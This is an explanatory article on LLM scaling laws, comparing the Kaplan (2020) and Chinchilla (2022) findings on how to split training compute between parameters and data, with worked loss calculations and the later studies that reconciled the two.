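# Whether training data and training stability, rather than parameter count alone, limit the scaling of large models

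## What does it mean for parameters, data or stability to limit scaling?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. For some years, developers improved their models mainly by adding more parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and by early 2022 the largest models of the same general design had more than 500 billion. But Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues pointed out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that most of these models had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

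Many researchers now think that adding parameters is not enough, and that a larger model also needs more text and training methods that keep the run from breaking down. This view combines several claims that rest on quite different evidence. To distinguish them, readers need to know how training works, how researchers score it and what it costs.

### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and takes most of the computation. Developers collect a large body of text, called a corpus, and split it into tokens, which are on average a little shorter than words. For example, the corpus used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens.

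The model starts with random parameters. At each position in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the probability of the right tokens. A gradient step slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that makes those tokens more likely, and pretraining consists of repeating this step many times.

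Three settings govern each training step. The batch is the amount of text the model processes before the step. The learning rate sets how much the parameters change, and it usually rises at the start of a run and falls towards the end. The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into those changes, typically using earlier gradients as well. Most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each batch and an optimiser called Adam. Batches have since grown a great deal. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a comparison of two newer optimisers, uses 25 million tokens per step. Poor settings can make a run learn slowly, or make its loss jump and sometimes never recover.

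### What the loss measures

Training reduces the pretraining loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token on average. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the model, reading from the left, gives "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.02. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 3.00, 1.39 and 3.91, and the pretraining loss is their average, 2.77. If a better model doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04 and the other probabilities stay the same, the average falls to 2.53.

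A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can do that on real text, because most sentences could have continued in several ways. The loss therefore has a floor above zero, though nobody knows its exact value.

The loss is in nats if it is computed with natural logarithms and in bits if it is computed with base-2 logarithms. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the loss in bits is the smallest average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help. Raising *e* to the power of the loss in nats gives the perplexity, which is why the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 2.77 nats is a perplexity of about 16, the same uncertainty as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

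In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed this number as a common measure for comparing developers' models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mostly welcomes the proposal but raises two problems. The loss leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, which now accounts for a large part of a model's usefulness. It also varies with the test text and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder guesses per sentence. Some researchers avoid the tokenizer problem by dividing the total surprise by the number of bytes in the text. The loss is still the best measure available for studying what limits scaling, provided that the models are compared on the same corpus with the same tokenizer.

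### What a training run costs

Researchers measure training compute, C, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications. A simple rule gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of 6. Nearly all of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. For each token, the forward pass multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One gives the gradient for the parameters, and the other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation.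 The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter for each token, which brings the total to six.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their theory by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of this size and this amount of data, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need almost 19 years to complete them.

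The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism that compares tokens with one another, which takes more compute as the text the model reads at once gets longer. For a large model, this omission matters little until the text reaches tens of thousands of tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate.

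All this describes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which replace some of the dense blocks with sets of parallel blocks, the experts, and use a small router to send each token to only a few of them. For these models, the compute formula should count only active parameters, the ones used for any one token, rather than total parameters. The model in *EMO* (2026) has 14 billion parameters in total, but each token uses 8 of 128 experts and so about 1 billion parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations, a fourteenth of what a dense model of the same total size would take. Those trillion tokens amount to 1,000 per active parameter but only about 71 per total parameter, so anyone making a claim about the right amount of data per parameter has to specify which count they are using.

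### What counts as a limiting factor

The limiting factor in a training run is the input that would lower the loss most if it alone were increased. Parameters and tokens come in different units, so the fair comparison is between equal proportional increases, such as whether doubling the parameters or doubling the tokens lowers the loss more when the other is held fixed. The idea dates back to the first scaling studies, in which Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly with parameters, data or compute only "when not bottlenecked by the other two".

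A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs makes the test easy to carry out:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is their estimate of the floor. The middle term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about as much compute but a very different split between parameters and tokens.

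| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Parameter penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |
| Fall in loss if parameters double | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Fall in loss if tokens double | 0.044 | 0.029 |

The differences look tiny because most of the loss is a floor that neither more parameters nor more data can lower. Gopher's loss was only about 0.30 above that floor. Data was its limiting factor, since doubling the data would have removed four times as much of that 0.30 as doubling the parameters.

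The limiting factor identified this way can depend on the fitted constants. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to a different corpus and much smaller models, of at most 600 million parameters, and got noticeably different constants. With these constants, data still limits Gopher, by about two to one, but parameters become the limiting factor for Chinchilla. Extrapolating this far from small models is risky, but the pattern makes sense. Almost any reasonable constants identify the same limiting factor in a lopsided run, but near the best balance the two gains are nearly equal, so the label means little.

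The table also assumes that the developer has the resources for the doubling. Developers usually have a fixed budget, and what limits scaling depends on the kind of budget.

If compute C cannot grow, then by the 6ND rule doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula predicts that this would raise the loss by 0.017. It predicts that doubling the parameters while keeping all 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes twice the compute, would lower the loss by 0.018. Whether more parameters would help therefore depends on what happens to the data. Under a fixed compute budget, the limiting factor is compute itself, and the useful question is how to divide it between parameters and tokens.

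A developer may have plenty of compute but no more fresh text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes this case by separating unique tokens, U, from training tokens, D, which equal U times the number of passes over the corpus. More compute can still raise D, but only by repeating text. Qin and colleagues count each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one, between zero and one, and in their experiments the total gain from repetition levels off until further passes add almost nothing. The developer could still add parameters, but under the Hoffmann formula even an infinitely large model trained on only 1.4 trillion fresh tokens could not get its loss below 1.85. Under the same formula, a 70-billion-parameter model with unlimited fresh text could not get below 1.77 without more parameters.

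A third kind of budget is the compute needed to run the finished model. Each answer uses compute in proportion to the model's active parameters, so a developer who expects heavy use may cap the size in advance. Once the size is fixed, only more tokens can lower the loss, even far beyond the point where a larger model would have reached the same loss with less training compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) runs separate experiments for three regimes, in which text is scarce, text is plentiful, or using the model takes a lot of compute, and this separation seems right. Memory on the chips can also run short. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general criterion, the gain in performance per unit of whichever resource is constrained.

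Stability fits this scheme less neatly because it is not a quantity that anyone can double. The formula has no term for it and describes only runs that finished with sensible settings. Poor settings can raise the loss even when a run finishes. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model ends up noticeably worse if its learning rate follows a schedule planned for a run more than 25 per cent longer than the real one. The definition can be extended to cover both failed runs and runs with poor settings. Stability limits a run when better training methods, with the same parameters and data, would lower the loss more than doubling either would.

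### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Data and stability limit scaling" can mean that parameters and data should grow in proportion, that the supply of data is finite, or that large training runs fail without special techniques. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

The proportion claim is about the best use of a compute budget, so it doesn't depend on text being scarce or expensive. Researchers can test it by training many models of different sizes with the same compute, finding which does best, and repeating this at larger budgets. The claim holds if the best model size and the best number of training tokens grow at about the same rate. If one grows much faster than the other, or the balance varies a lot between corpora, the claim is either false or only a rule of thumb for particular settings. Direct comparisons between models are also evidence. Chinchilla,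 with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training tokens, did better on a wide range of tasks.

The supply claim is about the world's stock of text. It usually rests on two growth rates, which *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives as 3 per cent a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. If parameters and data grow in proportion, four times the compute calls for twice the tokens, so demand for text doubles each year while supply grows by 3 per cent. Demand would still outgrow supply if data grew much more slowly than model size, as Kaplan and colleagues thought it should. Under their rule, demand would rise by about 45 per cent a year.

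*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) draws the strongest conclusion from this mismatch, calling compute "effectively unbounded" and data "the true limiting factor". That goes too far, because the cost of chips and electricity also limits compute. Demand for data will overtake supply if both growth trends last, but the date depends on how much unused text there is now. Better evidence that data supply limits scaling would be developers running out of good unique text and gaining little from repeating it. A large unused stock would count against the claim, as would evidence that repeated, filtered or machine-written text works nearly as well as fresh text.

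The stability claim is about engineering. In the most telling experiment, researchers train models of increasing size with the same recipe, see the small ones finish and the large ones diverge, and then get the large ones to finish by changing one thing. If small models fail in the same way whenever the learning rate is too high, size is not the root cause, although it may still narrow the range of safe settings. Large runs that finish with ordinary methods would count against the claim more directly, but published runs are a skewed sample because developers have little reason to write up failures. Even if the claim is true, stability might not limit scaling today. If the techniques that prevent divergence are well known and easy to apply, large runs can depend on them completely while something else limits scaling.

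## How much data does a larger model need?

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues gave the first influential answer, that a larger model needs only a little more data. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that as the compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed this rule would build a model 5.4 times as large (10^0.73) and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens (10^0.27).

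### Why the 2020 rule favoured parameters

The rule comes from how quickly two penalties shrank in these experiments. One was the extra loss from a model being small, and the other was the extra loss from stopping training after few steps. Doubling the parameters cut the size penalty by about 5 per cent, while doubling the steps cut the training penalty by about 41 per cent. The training penalty therefore soon became small as training continued, and most extra compute reduced the loss more when used for a larger model.

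Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". They calculated that a developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level the model would eventually reach. They assumed that researchers usually train to within about 2 per cent of that level. A developer who stopped earlier could reach the same loss with 65 per cent less compute by training a model 2.7 times as large for about an eighth as many steps.

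They also recognized that the rule would eventually fail. In separate experiments on limited datasets, they found that data must grow as N^0.74 to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training text so closely that it predicts new text worse. If model size followed the rule, data would have to grow as C^0.54, twice the exponent the rule gave for data. At some scale, the rule would therefore predict a lower loss than the amount of data it prescribed could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. Within two years, the largest training runs were using about that much compute.

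### The 300-billion-token models

OpenAI was the first to apply the rule at scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, cites the scaling analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The 2.7-billion-parameter model took about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million parameters.

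Other developers trained larger models on about as many tokens as GPT-3. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, *Scaling Language Models*, 2021). Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens (*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, 2022). Training tokens per parameter fell from 1.7 for GPT-3 to 1.1 for Gopher and 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG.

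A shortage of text doesn't explain these choices. OpenAI had a corpus of about 500 billion tokens, and the Megatron-Turing corpus held 339 billion. Rae and colleagues had collected 2.35 trillion tokens and used 12.8 per cent of them.

The 2020 rule also gave these developers no reason to think they were using too little data. DeepMind put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ operations. For that much compute, Kaplan and colleagues' published constants give a model of about 485 billion parameters trained on roughly 200 billion tokens. By that standard, Gopher was too small and was trained on more data than it needed.

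### Three ways to estimate the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, revisited the question in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, from about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. The team used three methods to estimate how the best model size and number of tokens grow with compute.

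In the first method, they trained models with between 70 million and 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. In every run, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the planned end. They smoothed the loss curves and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, which gave them the best model size and token count at each level. In the power laws they fitted to these points, both grew with compute raised to the power 0.50.

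In the second method, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget. Models to the left of the lowest point had too few parameters, and models to the right used up the budget after too few tokens. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point. Across the nine budgets, the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best token count as C^0.51, where C is compute.

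This method is the easiest to trust because it compares finished runs that used the same amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated it on two other datasets. The exponents for parameters and tokens were 0.50 and 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 and 0.47 on computer code from GitHub.

The third method fitted a formula for the loss to the final results of the runs from the first two, then used it to find the split of compute between parameters and tokens that minimises the loss. This gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

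The three results come from overlapping sets of runs, so they are not independent, but they rest on different assumptions. Only the third method needs a formula for the loss, and only the first uses losses from unfinished runs. All three assume that the trend continues well beyond the experiments, because Gopher's budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets.

If the trend continues, the large models of the time had far too little training data for their size. The table gives the first method's estimates. Its row for Megatron-Turing NLG uses the estimate for a slightly smaller model with 520 billion parameters.

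| Model | Parameters | Tokens used | Compute-optimal tokens for that size | Compute this would take, relative to Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.7 trillion | 6.7 times |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.9 trillion | 17 times |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 11 trillion | 60 times |
| Hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | – | 21 trillion | 221 times |

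To follow this advice with Gopher's compute budget, a developer would have had to train a smaller model, because training one of Gopher's size on more data would have exceeded that budget. The three methods put the best size at 40 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### Testing the prediction

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested their rule against the 2020 rule on a small scale. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under the older rule and 2.86 billion under their first method. They trained models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The formula C = 6ND gives about 35 billion training tokens for the larger model and about 60 billion for the smaller one. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

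DeepMind's large test was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used about as much compute as Gopher's, and the extra text came from the same corpus. The table compares the two models' scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied language and reasoning tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
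| RACE-h | reading comprehension, high-school level | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA | predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions | factual questions, five examples given | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common false answers | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| Winogrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a sensible continuation | 79.2 | 80.8 |
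| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Its average score of 67.6 per cent in March 2022 also exceeded the 63.4 per cent that a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach in June 2023. Running Chinchilla takes about a quarter of Gopher's compute for each token.

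Some of this improvement came from changes other than the new split between parameters and data. DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with an improved version of the Adam optimiser, stored the parameters more precisely during training, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of texts. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new optimiser and the extra precision together on a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla's training text was also more than four times as long as Gopher's, so it was more likely to contain passages from the tests. The researchers therefore put less weight on tests of plain text prediction, where such leaks matter most.

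DeepMind also trained each of the two large models only once. The small test used the same recipe for both models, but with less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute. The large test was at full scale but changed several things at once. Both tests favoured the smaller model, and they are unlikely to have done so for unrelated reasons. The evidence that Gopher had too many parameters for its compute budget is strong, although the benchmark gaps overstate how much the split between parameters and data contributed on its own.

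### The loss formula

The third method's formula makes it possible to calculate the best split for any budget:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This is the same formula as before, with E, A, B, α and β standing for the five fitted numbers.

E is the lowest possible loss. The size penalty, A / N^α, is how far above E the loss of a perfectly trained model with N parameters would be. The data penalty, B / D^β, arises because a real model takes a finite number of training steps on a finite sample of text. Adding parameters or data reduces only the corresponding penalty. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula also assumes every token is new to the model, so it doesn't apply directly to repeated text.

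The exponents α and β set how quickly each penalty shrinks. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published came from a fitting procedure that stopped too early, so the calculations below use those of Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), who refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* to data points recovered from a published graph:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

With these exponents, halving the size penalty takes 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 6.7 times as many tokens. Theory offers only loose guidance on the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues note that for simple two-layer networks the size penalty should fall in proportion to 1 / N^0.5, and that the data penalty can't be expected to fall faster than 1 / D^0.5. Both fitted exponents are well below 0.5, so real models improve more slowly than these rates.

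### Finding the best split

With a fixed budget, C = 6ND, so choosing N also settles D, which must equal C / (6N). Putting this into the formula leaves only one unknown:

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out. To find that point, take the derivative with respect to N, set it to zero and multiply by N. The result is:

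αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Raising N by 1 per cent lowers the loss by about a hundredth of the left side, and raising D by 1 per cent lowers it by about a hundredth of the right side. At the best split the two sides are equal, so a small proportional increase in parameters helps as much as the same proportional increase in data. Otherwise, the limiting factor is data if the right side is larger and parameters if the left side is larger.

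Replacing D with C / (6N) and collecting the powers of N gives:

N^(α+β) = (αA / βB) × (C / 6)^β

Taking the root of both sides gives the best number of parameters, and dividing C / 6 by that number gives the best number of tokens:

N = G × (C / 6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α/(α+β))

Here G stands for (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)), which doesn't depend on the budget.

The exponent for parameters has β, the data exponent, in the numerator because a large β makes the data penalty shrink quickly as tokens are added. A few extra tokens are then enough to keep the two penalties in balance, and most of the new compute can go into parameters. The 2020 rule came from a fit of this kind, in which the data penalty shrank much faster than the penalty for small model size.

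If α and β are equal, both growth exponents are one half. Quadrupling the compute then doubles both the parameters and the tokens, so the two grow proportionally and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every budget.

The fitted exponents α and β are close to equal. They differ by about as much as the standard error of each, which Besiroglu and colleagues put at about 0.02. With their values, N grows as C^0.513 and D as C^0.487. The table shows what each rule recommends as compute grows.

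| Increase in compute | Parameters, 2020 rule | Tokens, 2020 rule | Parameters, refitted formula | Tokens, refitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10.6 times | 9.4 times |

Each time compute grows tenfold, the number of tokens per parameter falls by about two thirds under the 2020 rule, but by only about 6 per cent under the refitted formula. The two studies disagreed mainly because they counted parameters and set up their smaller runs differently.

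If α equals β, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as models grow. That ratio is (B / A)^(1/α), so it depends heavily on the fitted values of A and B. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes both exponents at one third, fits the remaining constants to the Chinchilla runs and gets about 36 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) lets the exponents vary and gets about 20. The claim that data should grow in proportion to model size is therefore better supported than any particular ratio.

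### What Gopher's budget could have bought

The formula can now be applied to Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

With the refitted constants, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9, so αA / βB is 0.220. Raising this to the power 1 / 0.7136 gives G = 0.1196. C / 6 is 9.6 × 10²², and (C / 6)^0.5126 is 6.04 × 10¹¹. Multiplying this by G gives the best number of parameters, about 7.2 × 10¹⁰, or 72 billion. Dividing C / 6 by the number of parameters gives 1.33 trillion tokens, or about 18 per parameter.

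DeepMind made almost the same choice for Chinchilla. This agreement tests the arithmetic and the refit more than it adds new evidence for the rule, because the constants come from the same experiments DeepMind used to choose Chinchilla's size.

The next table puts four ways of spending roughly this budget into the formula.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
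| 2020 rule | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.042 | 0.154 | 2.013 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Best split | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so its size penalty is larger. But its data penalty is smaller by almost twice that difference, so its overall loss is lower.

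A difference of 0.026 in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. According to the formula, a well-balanced run could reach Gopher's loss with about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, less than half of what DeepMind reported using. Gopher was almost four times the best size, and smaller mistakes in size matter much less. A model half or twice the best size, trained with the same compute, would have a loss only about 0.005 higher, and a balanced run could match it with about 16 per cent less compute. Kaplan and colleagues similarly calculated that a model could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size and need at most 20 per cent more compute.

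Data limited Gopher more than parameter count did. Its data penalty of 0.132 was 2.6 times its size penalty of 0.050. Strictly, each penalty should first be multiplied by its exponent, as in the balance equation, which raises the ratio to 2.8. Doubling Gopher's tokens would have lowered its loss by 0.030, and doubling its parameters by 0.011. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published widen the gap to about four to one, so the refit weakens the result, but data is still the main limit. For Chinchilla, doubling either tokens or parameters would lower the loss by about 0.017, so neither was the main limit.

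Giving Gopher infinitely many parameters would have lowered its loss by only 0.050, the part of the loss due to its limited size. Training the same model on about 1.1 trillion tokens would have lowered the loss by the same amount. This would have taken 3.7 times the compute, but less than half of the text DeepMind had already collected. Gopher was trained on too few tokens because DeepMind used its compute budget for more parameters, although it still had plenty of unused text.

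## Why did the scaling studies disagree, and how firm is the ratio of twenty tokens per parameter?

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated C^0.50 and attributed the difference to the learning rate. Kaplan's team had planned one long schedule for all its runs, so the learning rate hardly fell in the shorter ones. In 2024, two groups working independently tested this explanation and found that it accounts for very little of the disagreement. They instead pointed to the parameters that the 2020 study had left out of its count and to its use of settings for small models that suited larger ones.

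### The parameters that the 2020 study left out

A language model starts with an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and ends with an output layer, which turns such a list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of their parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without them. This hardly matters for a large model, but it leaves out most of the parameters in a very small one.

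Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what the omission does to the exponent. They found that this formula describes the Chinchilla family of models well:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N counts only the non-embedding parameters. In a model with a billion of these, embeddings add less than 5 per cent to the count. In a model with 10 million, embeddings make up about half of the total, and in a model with one million, more than four fifths.

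When nearly all parameters are embeddings, the total grows roughly as the cube root of N, so multiplying N by eight only about doubles it. The size penalty then shrinks with N as 1 / N^(α/3) instead of 1 / N^α. With α/3 in the formula for the optimum, the best size grows as C^0.76, compared with C^0.51 for the full count. A researcher who studied only tiny models would therefore conclude that size should grow much faster than data, even if Hoffmann and colleagues' formula were exactly right.

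Pearce and Song checked this by using that formula to generate loss curves for 20 imaginary models in the 2020 study's size range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out. Changing the learning rate schedule had much less effect. The exponent rose slightly, from 0.46 with one decaying schedule per model to 0.49 with six schedules of different lengths, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues expected a decrease.

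### Settings that held small models back

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2020 procedure and then corrected its flaws one at a time, using more than 900 training runs and 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Their starting point was higher than the published 0.73 because that figure includes a correction for batch size. Kaplan and colleagues' raw result was 0.88.

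The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages. The last column shows how the best number of tokens per parameter varied across compute budgets.

| Procedure | Exponent for best model size | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer's compute counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
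| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer accounts for about 10 per cent of the compute in the larger models and about 90 per cent in the smallest, so ignoring it greatly understated how much compute small models used.

The 2020 study used a warmup in every run, raising the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, this was as long as the whole compute-optimal run, or longer, so they needed extra tokens just to get past it. The measured best token count was therefore too high at small compute budgets, which made it seem to grow slowly as budgets increased.

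The batch size caused a similar problem. With half a million tokens in each batch, a small model reached its best token count in only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, and made the Adam optimiser average over more past gradients when batches were small. This brought the exponent to 0.50 without any learning rate decay. Decay lowers the loss, especially in longer runs, but barely changes the best split between parameters and data.

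At Chinchilla's compute budget, the tuned fit gives an optimal model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's. On a second corpus, OpenWebText2, the exponent fell from 0.86 to 0.52 over the same steps.

The two studies agree that the counting contributed to the gap but disagree about how much. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to it, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments it explains a little over a third. Porian and colleagues' account is probably closer to the truth, because it also explains the raw figure of 0.88 and draws on about a thousand times as much compute. However, they tuned their settings on models trained at exactly 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They estimated from their tuning runs that the effect was small.

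All of these flaws are worst in small models and shrink as models grow. The 2020 exponent described an effect specific to small models, and OpenAI extrapolated it to a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the study.

### Repairing the third method

Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods also disagreed with each other, though by less. The first two gave about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the loss formula from the third gave about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues, who did not have access to the original data, tried to find out why.

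They converted a scatter plot of the training runs from the paper's PDF to a vector format and read the position and colour of every dot. The position gave a run's model size and compute, and the colour gave its loss. The plot's colour scale had only 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They extracted 245 runs, set aside five with very little data for their model size and unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

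Their fit differed from the published one for two reasons. First, Hoffmann and colleagues had minimised the average error over their runs instead of the sum. Both measures reach their minimum at the same point, but the average is hundreds of times smaller, which made the fitting program stop too early. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this. Second, the paper rounded the data exponent to 0.28, although the fitted value in its source files was 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone inflates the data penalty by 13 per cent.

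The early stop also explains why the error bars were implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, but each refit stopped close to where it started, so all the refits gave nearly the same estimate. The corrected exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02.

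With this correction, the three methods give exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51, and all imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that counting the models' parameters in different ways makes no meaningful difference to these results. They also distorted the counts deliberately. Additive and systematic errors, which include leaving out the embeddings, affected the results most and could make the best ratio change with compute.

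The analysis of the 2022 runs therefore looks sound. But all three methods use the same runs, mostly on the same corpus, so their agreement can't show that other text or another training recipe would also give a ratio of 20.

### Do the two penalties simply add?

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds a size penalty to a data penalty. This implies that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much data the model has. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, replaced the sum with a more general form:

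L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the old formula. If k is less than 1, extra parameters help more when there is more data, and vice versa. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula linked parameters and data in a similar way.

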